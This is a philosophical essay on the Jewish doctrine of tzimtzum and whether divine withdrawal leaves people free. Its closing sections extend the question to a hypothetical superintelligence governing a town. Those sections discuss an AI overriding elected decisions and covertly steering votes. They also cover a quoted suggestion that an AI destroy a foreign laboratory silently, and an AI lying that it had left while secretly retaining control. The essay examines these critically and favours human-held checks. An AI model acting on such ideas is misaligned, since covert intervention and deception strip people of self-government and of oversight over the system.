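Jonathan Sacks (1948–2020), a chief rabbi in Britain, saw freedom as the purpose of the contraction. When the Israelites left Egypt, God led them the long way round because they might have turned back at the sight of war. In *The Role of Time in Social Transformation*, published by the Rabbi Sacks Legacy, Sacks takes up Maimonides' discussion of why God did not give them courage instead. According to Maimonides, God sometimes changes nature by a miracle but never changes human nature.

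Sacks writes that God could easily have made a billion computers to sing his praises, but their praise would not have been worship. By creating human beings, God accepted a limit on himself and had to be patient with them. Sacks calls this limit tzimtzum and says that through it God gave humanity "the freedom to grow".

Sacks gives another reason for the limit in *Two Narratives of Creation*, arguing that beings with free will could not exist if they could feel God's presence everywhere. At Sinai the Israelites begged Moses to speak to them himself because they thought hearing God any longer would kill them. Sacks compares God to a parent who lets go so that a child can learn to walk, even though the child will fall.

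If God must not be perceptible everywhere, he can conceal himself without leaving. Sacks often writes of God as hidden, and connects *olam*, "universe", with *ne'elam*, "hidden". The same root appears in the command not to hide from lost property.

In *A Holy Nation*, another essay from Rabbi Sacks Legacy, Sacks sounds more like Emden. He says that God and something other than God cannot occupy the same space, so God contracted his presence to make room. Taken strictly, this requires a literal withdrawal, but it explains only how the world can exist and not why the people in it are free. Sacks also rejects deism, the view that God made the world and then left it alone, because a completely hidden God would seem not to exist.

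Sacks's claim that God never changes human nature requires a limit on what God does. A God who is present can leave a person to decide, and a God who has withdrawn can still reach in and change that person's mind. So the freedom to grow that Sacks describes does not depend on where God's essence is. It fits Luzzatto's account best. It also fits the literalist view that only the light withdrew, if less light means less control. It does not fit a figurative reading in which nothing really exists besides God, because then God has nobody to set free.

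*Q&A: Tzimtzum*, a 2025 exchange on Michael Abraham's website, supports this conclusion. In it, a reader calls human choice the greatest contraction of all because it creates a power that can act without instructions, and compares this to God's making another god. Abraham asks why choice should count as a contraction, unless the reader means that God does not know what people will choose. But the reader's point is important because, if people determine their own choices, God leaves at least one kind of event for others to settle. This limits his action even if he is fully present. Abraham's comparison with a flat sheet in a room does not help here, since he says it applies only to how physical objects occupy space.

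Sacks says that God never violates free will "on principle", but he admits that Pharaoh looks like an exception, since the Bible says God hardened his heart. He refers readers to Maimonides' code of law, which holds that some people sin so badly that God punishes them by withholding the chance to repent. This punishment may be just, because Pharaoh had already misused his freedom, but it means that God can take away a person's power to choose and has sometimes done so.

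### The purse under three readings

On the literal reading, God's infinite light is absent from the park, and if Ricchi was right, God's essence is absent too. The ray still keeps the woman and the purse in existence, and God still governs both. Although nothing in this account forces her to return the purse, God's withdrawal doesn't guarantee that he will let her decide.

God's withdrawal alone would not give a person the distance from him that free choice requires. Ricchi thought that creatures cannot tell the trace in the vacated space from Ein Sof, so the trace could presumably overwhelm them just as much. A God who had withdrawn could also still call to a person from heaven, as he does to several people in the Bible. To create that distance, God must also keep himself out of sight.

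A woman who finds money on a park bench might look around for witnesses before deciding whether to keep it. On the Chabad reading, God is present there and is creating her as she looks, but she notices only the park. As long as God's presence stays concealed, she can feel tempted and hesitate. If she reached complete *bittul* (self-nullification), she would no longer feel separate from God, and keeping the money would probably not tempt her. Pursuing *bittul*, Chabad's religious aim, therefore gradually removes a condition that God set up to make choice possible, which is another reason why *bittul* has to remain incomplete.

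Suppose a woman has to decide what to do with another person's purse. Chaim of Volozhin would say that, from our side, she and the owner are separate people, the purse belongs to the owner, and the decision is hers. In the first part of *Nefesh ha-Chaim*, he also taught that human actions build up or damage the higher worlds, so her decision affects far more than the owner's money. From God's side, there is no woman or purse, and so no choice for anyone to determine. He warned against dwelling on God's side, which helps stop her from using that thought to escape the choice.

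| | Literal withdrawal | Chabad | Chaim of Volozhin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she the author of her choice? | Yes, if God sustains her without deciding for her | Yes, if she is a real subject whom God sustains without deciding for her; no, if only God exists | Yes from our side, on the same condition; from God's side there is no chooser |
| Can she choose without God's presence overwhelming her? | Yes, if God is also hidden | Yes, because God conceals himself | Yes, because she meets God only from our side |
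| Is she free from anyone's power to intervene at will? | No, because God still governs from above | No, because God is present and only hidden | No, because God rules the world from our side too |

The last row is the same for all three. Concealment can remove the feeling that God is watching, but it does not reduce his power. A literal withdrawal moves God's essence or reduces his light, but the literalists held that his providence remains complete, so he would still fully govern the world.

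Sedley suggests that the different readings affect whether people respond to a tragedy by taking practical steps or by reciting psalms. They may also affect what the woman thinks about at the bench. But they do not change her duty to return the purse or God's ability to stop her from keeping it.

To pass the mastery test, the contraction would have to affect God's power itself. Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher whose mother was murdered at Auschwitz, proposed this in *The Concept of God after Auschwitz*. He thought God had completely given up the power to intervene in the physical world, and noted that this went further than Luria's contraction. In Jonas's world, God could not stop the woman, but he also could not rescue anyone, which few of the kabbalists in this dispute would have accepted.

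### Can a perfectly good God be a master?

In *Divine domination*, Toni Alimi (2025) argues that the God of traditional theism dominates human beings and that this is unjust. His main example is Job, who loses his children and property and complains that he has no fair way to answer God, who is both his accuser and his judge. Job cannot appeal to anyone above God. A slave may be able to run away or rebel, but nobody can escape a God who is everywhere or successfully rebel against one who is all-powerful.

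The natural reply is that dependence on a perfectly good creator is nothing like slavery. If a master's power is wrong because even a kind master could become cruel and treat his slaves arbitrarily, then God's power is harmless, because God is good by nature and his goodness cannot fail.

This reply identifies a real difference between God and any human master, but it does not remove every danger. A perfectly good being may have reasons to act against one person's interests for the sake of someone else, and believers often explain suffering this way. Perhaps the owner of the purse needs the cash for medicine, and God makes the woman return it. That could be the best thing to do, but she could neither predict nor prevent it. As Alimi points out, the more convincing believers find such explanations of suffering, the less they can rely on God's goodness to rule out unwelcome interference.

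A theist can also say that God does not interfere with choices people would otherwise have had, because without him they would have no choices at all. This shows that dependence by itself is not domination, just as people depend on oxygen without being dominated by it. But God, unlike oxygen, has a will and could decide to override people's choices. The objection is to that power, and being the source of their lives does not obviously entitle him to it.

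Parents are the usual example of people who have authority over those they brought into existence, and Nicholas Hadsell has defended God's authority on this basis. Swan (2026), in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, answers that parenthood is the wrong model for God's relation to mature, rational creatures. The same objection applies to Sacks's image of a parent who lets go of a child learning to walk. That child eventually becomes an adult who can leave home and call the police if the parent tries to drag her back. Nobody ever gains that kind of protection against God, however far he steps back.

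The theist does better by separating freedom from justice. Pettit mentions that Niko Kolodny has challenged how much non-domination matters for what the law and the state should do. Kolodny thinks people's main legitimate complaint is about being placed below another human being. If so, the slave has a complaint that the woman does not, because nobody is insulted by ranking below God. Similarly, a patient under anaesthetic is completely in the surgeon's power but may have no complaint. God's rule could therefore be just even though the woman is not free from his power.

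Traditional Jewish texts openly accept God's mastery. In Leviticus, God calls the Israelites "my servants", and the Talmud adds that they are therefore not the servants of servants. It uses this to justify a hired worker's right to quit in the middle of the day. Sacks similarly says that God's sovereignty limits every human ruler and gives prophets the right to criticise kings. On this view, God's mastery protects the woman from other masters, but not from God.

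Sacks also insists that God sought the people's consent at Sinai. Two Talmudic stories describe a God who accepts limits that people can hold him to. In one, God holds the mountain over the people's heads until they accept the Torah, and a rabbi objects that this would give them grounds to disown the agreement. In the other, the rabbis outvote a voice from heaven on a point of law, and God laughs and says that his children have defeated him.

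Alimi thinks a solution would require God to give people something like the power to block his interference. The best version for a theist would rest on a promise. If God has promised to leave people's choices to them, and a perfectly good being cannot break a promise, he cannot override the woman's choice whenever he likes. Pettit would still object that only God's own character enforces the promise, whereas a freed slave has courts and neighbours to protect her. That seems less worrying when God's character cannot change. But the promise would also need terms for when God may make an exception, as Maimonides thought he did with Pharaoh, and the woman has no say in those terms.

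## Whether people would be free in a space left by a superintelligence

A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than any person at nearly every kind of thinking, and nobody has built one. The mathematician Irving John Good refined the idea in the 1960s, reasoning that machines could improve themselves until they surpassed people. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes such claims as extrapolations, not observations. The question here is whether people would be free if such a system existed, held great power over human affairs and then stepped back.

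Capability alone gives a system no power over anyone, just as the cleverest adviser has no power over people who can ignore her. But some writers expect a superintelligence to hold power too. *What Kind of AI God Should We Create*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton that withdrew would be the nearest technological counterpart to the God of Luria's story.

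### What writers have taken from the Jewish sources

*The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem* (2025), an essay by Sigal Samuel for Vox, begins with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with the other sages about a point of law and called on miracles to support him. A carob tree uprooted itself, a stream ran backwards, and the walls of the study hall began to cave in. Finally a voice from heaven declared that he was right. Rabbi Joshua answered by quoting Deuteronomy, that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stood.

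Samuel asks whether people should want an "AI god" even if its values were perfect, and she takes the story to mean that they should not simply do what such an AI tells them. She put the question to two AI researchers who share the rabbis' names. Yoshua Bengio agreed with his namesake. He said human preferences come from emotion and empathy as well as reason, so even a godlike intelligence could not decide for us what we want. Eliezer Yudkowsky was more willing to let it decide. When asked about something as grave as dropping a bomb, he was "broadly okay with it" if 80 percent of humanity, knowing everything the system knew, would be 80 percent coherent in what they wanted.

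Samuel connects the story with Hick's epistemic distance, and suggests that an AI might keep a similar distance from people. But in the story everyone in the study hall hears God, and the sages still outvote him, because he has already given them the law to interpret. The story therefore supports a limit on authority better than it supports hiding. A superintelligence could tell people openly that they were wrong, as long as its opinion did not settle the matter.

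The ruling also concerns law, and does not permit anyone to ignore facts. An essay in The Jerusalem Post by the chief executive of the insurance company Lemonade similarly argues that a tradition that values healing can accept better diagnostic tools, but should hesitate to hand over self-government, moral judgment and the weighing of collective priorities. On this reading, Rabbi Joshua thought human deliberation was valuable whether or not it reached the correct answer. The distinction is harder to make in practice, because a system that predicts how many patients will die under each plan has already done much of the weighing.

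Gedaliah Gurfein mentions tzimtzum directly in a January 2026 essay for The Jerusalem Post that promotes a class on AI and Jewish mysticism. He takes the doctrine to teach that hiddenness makes freedom possible. He writes that engineers try to remove uncertainty, but that uncertainty is sometimes the space in which conscience forms. Gurfein does not say whether God left or only hid. His point requires only concealment, though that would not be enough for a person who worried about what a hidden ruler could do to her.

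First Things' *AI and Jewish Mysticism* reports on an evening in New York whose speakers wanted a superintelligence to have "epistemic humility", or modesty about what it knows. The reporter wondered whether a machine built to be effectively omniscient could practise it. Even if it could, people would still be under its rule. The reporter also remarked that in the kabbalistic worldview divine light fills even the silicon atoms in a processor. If so, the machine is a created thing, like Shneur Zalman's stone. A kabbalist could therefore say that we would learn nothing about God's withdrawal from the machine's, since God would be as present or as absent in the empty data centre as he was before.

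Rosenberg, in *The Generative Limit*, comes closest to using the dispute itself. He applies the Chabad reading to the design of AI systems with many layers. At each boundary, an engineer chooses what one layer exposes to the next. Rosenberg calls every such choice a tzimtzum, because it determines what kind of receiver can exist on the other side, and he concludes that safety work belongs at all these boundaries, not just at a final filter on the output. But he is promoting his own system, the receivers he has in mind are mostly software, and he does not ask whether people are free.

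None of these writers considers whether it would matter if a superintelligence were only hiding and had not really left, and no published work seems to have applied the literal and figurative readings to that question. The analysis below therefore rests only on its own arguments.

### A town left to govern itself

Suppose a superintelligence has managed a town for thirty years and then announces that the town will govern itself. It still runs the power supply and monitors the town for catastrophes, such as an epidemic or a failing dam. It designed the schools, the courts and the voting rules, and it could overrule any decision the town council makes. The council votes to keep its small hospital open, although the system forecasts that sending patients to a larger one in the next city would save three lives a year.

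The monitoring is a kind of presence, since the system knows what happens in the town. It is a weaker kind than the one Shneur Zalman derived from God's knowledge, because a machine's knowledge is not its essence, and cameras in the town can send footage to computers a thousand miles away. The ability to overrule the council is power, and it requires no presence until the system uses it. The electricity involves both presence and power. Like the ray in the vacated space, it reaches into the town and sustains it, and anyone who can cut it off in January can make the council obey.

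The institutions are what remains of the superintelligence's earlier influence, as the trace is what remains of God's earlier light. They are now neither its presence nor its power, and they would survive if every computer were gone.

They matter most for authorship, the test of whether someone else determined the choice. The council's vote fails this test if the system chose the outcome, but not merely because the system shaped the voters, since everyone grows up with schools and laws that other people designed. A superintelligence might predict how each textbook would affect elections decades later, and pick the textbooks that would produce the council it wanted. If it only taught children to read, count and argue, the councillors would have made the decision themselves.

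The distance test is whether the system's presence overwhelms the councillors as they choose. A councillor who believes a far better mind is grading her every remark may vote for whatever it seems to prefer. She may also get used to being graded, as drivers get used to speed cameras.

The town clearly fails the mastery test. The system can overrule the council whenever it likes, and nobody can punish it for doing so. A promise to intervene only in a catastrophe limits the system only if somebody else defines "catastrophe" and can enforce the definition. Otherwise, although three deaths a year might not qualify, the system could count them as 150 over fifty years and call the hospital vote a catastrophe.

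Different kinds of withdrawal change these results in different ways:

| What the system does | Is the council the author of its choices? | Is it free from an overwhelming presence? | Is it free from the system's mastery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides, but keeps all its powers | Yes, if it does not steer the votes | Yes, while the secret holds | No |
| Leaves, but can return at will | Yes, if it did not plan the votes in advance | Mostly | No |
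| Stays as an open adviser, with no means of forcing anyone | Yes, if the councillors do not simply defer | Doubtful | Yes |
| Leaves for good | Yes, if it did not plan the votes in advance | Yes | Yes |

Whether a machine has left or is only hiding does not decide whether people have a master, and the same is true of God. A system that has really left but can come back fails the mastery test, just as a hidden one does. An adviser who sits in every meeting can pass it, if the town runs its own power station and the adviser has no other hold over anyone.

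### Fixed rules and personal steering

Yudkowsky wrote about a related problem in *Free to Optimize* (2009), long before Samuel interviewed him. He observes that courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it. On this view, judges provide a stable background against which people can improve their own lives, and don't have to produce the best result in every case. He thought a powerful AI might help people in the same way.

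He uses an example about money to show what could go wrong with more personal help. An AI that ensures a man has at least $1,000,000 predicts that he will earn $999,750 by his own efforts, so it gives him $250. The man seems to have earned 99.975 percent of the total himself. But if he had done nothing, the AI would have given him the whole million, so his work made no difference to whether he reached that sum.

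Now suppose the AI gives him $1,000,000 at the start, whatever he is going to do, and he earns another $999,750. The gift is four thousand times larger, yet it interferes less, because every dollar he earns adds a dollar to what he has. Yudkowsky admits that this makes the value of help depend on how the helper reached its decision, which is awkward for anyone designing a helper. A commenter on the essay suggested a simpler test, based on what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less hard.

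The same difference could arise in the town. If the system decides that hospital deaths must stay below a certain number, and quietly sends just enough extra doctors to ensure this, the council's decisions about the hospital stop affecting how many people die. If the system gave a fixed yearly grant instead, those decisions would still affect the number of deaths. The grant could leave the town freer even if it cost the system more than the doctors.

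Yudkowsky proposes a world with improved rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. He points out that nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because gravity does not adjust to anyone's needs. Electricity in the town could work like this if it came at a published price however the council voted. The response to catastrophes could work like a fuse, which breaks the circuit at a stated current no matter whose house it is in.

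Another commenter objected that rules good enough to improve human life might be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them, so people would still live under a controlling mind. This is a serious problem, especially for the word "catastrophe", which is much harder to define than a current. Yudkowsky thought that modern legal systems already fail his standard, because nobody can know all the regulations.

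Fixed rules help most with authorship, because they connect what people choose with what happens to them. But they do not end mastery if the superintelligence can rewrite them. A master who posts house rules makes his slaves' lives more predictable, but he can still change the rules.

Yudkowsky also told Samuel that if a superintelligence worked out that most people would want a certain laboratory in North Korea destroyed, it should destroy the laboratory, perhaps without telling anyone. Maybe, he said, it should be "the silent divine intervention", so that nobody has to choose whether to listen to a voice that knows better. This would spare people the position of the sages in the study hall, but the sages used their freedom by hearing the voice and answering it.

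The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, which considers an AI that hides how reliable its help is so that people will keep making an effort. He replied that people can want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do. The two positions are consistent only if silent interventions are rare and follow a rule that people accepted in advance. For example, the town could agree that the system may stop an epidemic at night without waking the council.

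### When people can no longer manage alone

A superintelligence could give up its power and still leave people unable to use their freedom. If it had run a town's power station for thirty years, perhaps nobody there would still know how to do it. After it handed over control and left, the council would ask it to come back on any terms when the first winter storm brought the lines down.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes how a whole society might reach this point under an AI that always acts in people's best interests. As the AI gets better at making decisions, people hand more of theirs over to it. They lose the skills they no longer practise, including critical thinking and caring for others, and institutions come to prefer the AI's judgment to human judgment. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who cannot. People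 could then either insist on deciding for themselves and do worse, or submit "as something of a slave".

Krook denies that comfort would make up for this. Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that slaves were happy, and visitors from the North heard them singing in the fields. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

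Krook believes that no reward could compensate for the loss of autonomy, but he also says it would become illogical for people to make their own decisions and get worse results. These claims can't both be right as they stand, because if autonomy is worth that much, it is logical to accept a worse result to keep it. His argument works better as an account of many small steps. Letting a machine choose tonight's dinner gives up almost no autonomy, and neither does letting it make the next choice, so a person can hand over nearly all her decisions without ever making one that looks foolish.

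It is also unclear how much ability people would lose. Yudkowsky notes that some children of very rich parents never become strong, because a hundred-million-dollar trust fund removes the need to try, but that others do well. The losses would presumably vary between people and between skills, so a town's residents might forget how to balance an electricity grid but still know how to argue about a hospital.

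The philosopher Ruth Chang told Samuel that people's skills and their sensitivity to values would atrophy if machines made all the decisions. She has written about hard choices, in which neither option is better but the two are not equal, such as a woman's choice between becoming a nun and becoming a mother. Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which studies how to align AI with what people value, wants to train AI systems to recognise such choices and say "I don't know". Chang accepted that such a system would leave many important questions unanswered, and thought people should want this.

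In a partial withdrawal, the system leaves certain decisions to people and stays involved in the rest. This has the advantage of keeping people in practice. The hospital vote could be one of these decisions, if no common scale measures care close to home against three lives a year. But if the system decides which choices are hard in this way, it also decides where people may govern themselves. The town would be safer with its own list of subjects reserved for people to decide, even if that list were cruder than the system's.

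The timing of the withdrawal also matters, because a system that spent five years training the town's engineers before leaving would do more for the town's freedom than one that left overnight. In Luria's story God has to make room before there is anyone to live in it, but a superintelligence would be withdrawing from people who had already arranged their lives around it.

### How a machine differs from God

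The literal reading, which caused Ergas so much trouble, is easier to apply to a machine than the figurative one. A computer occupies a place, has parts, ends at its casing and changes when somebody unplugs it, so it can literally leave. Knowing that it has left is harder, because software can leave copies behind and the townspeople might not be able to tell an absent system from a silent one, just as Ricchi thought creatures could not notice God's withdrawal. Inspectors might not find everything that a much cleverer system had hidden, but they could at least look for the buildings and electricity that large computers need.

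Because a machine is finite, people could also take power away from it. The town could build its own generators, cut the control lines and keep a switch that the system can't reach. Alimi's remedy for God's domination is a power to block God's interference, which is hard to picture, but with a machine it could be a locked room and a circuit breaker. It is uncertain whether such a barrier would hold against a superintelligence, and people would need to build it while they still could.

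People also do not owe their existence to a machine, since the town was there before the system arrived. No machine recreates the councillors at every instant, so there is no problem for authorship of the kind that continuous creation raised. The system may keep hospital patients alive by supplying power, but another supplier could do the same.

A machine also lacks the unfailing goodness that believers attribute to God. Its conduct would depend on how people built and trained it, and could change with the next version. The case against the kindly master therefore applies to it in full.

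If the system told the townspeople it had gone and then stayed, it would be lying to them about who governed the town. They would feel no pressure and could believe themselves free, while it reversed any decision it disliked and let them blame the result on bad luck. God's concealment need not be deceptive in this way, because Shneur Zalman published his account of it for anyone to read. The system could also keep details secret without deceiving people who knew it was there, just as police who openly say they use unmarked cars need not identify them.

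Finally, people would have made the superintelligence. Jewish Journal's *Can We Train This Cute Baby Tiger?* compares them to God for this reason. In Genesis, God makes human beings from dust, and they acquire more knowledge than he intended. People are now making AI out of sand, and they face the choice he faced, whether to train their creation or destroy it. People can therefore set terms for a superintelligence before it has any power, which no creature could do with God.

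But the makers and the townspeople are probably not the same people. *Artificial Superintelligence & Why the Alignment Problem Can't Be Solved*, an excerpt Loncar published from an event with Rabbi Simon Jacobson, attributes the failure of alignment to the people doing the aligning, who are not aligned themselves. If a company owns the system, it can order the machine out of the town and back in. The council would then have to apply the mastery test to the company, whose directors might live several hundred miles away and not intend to withdraw.
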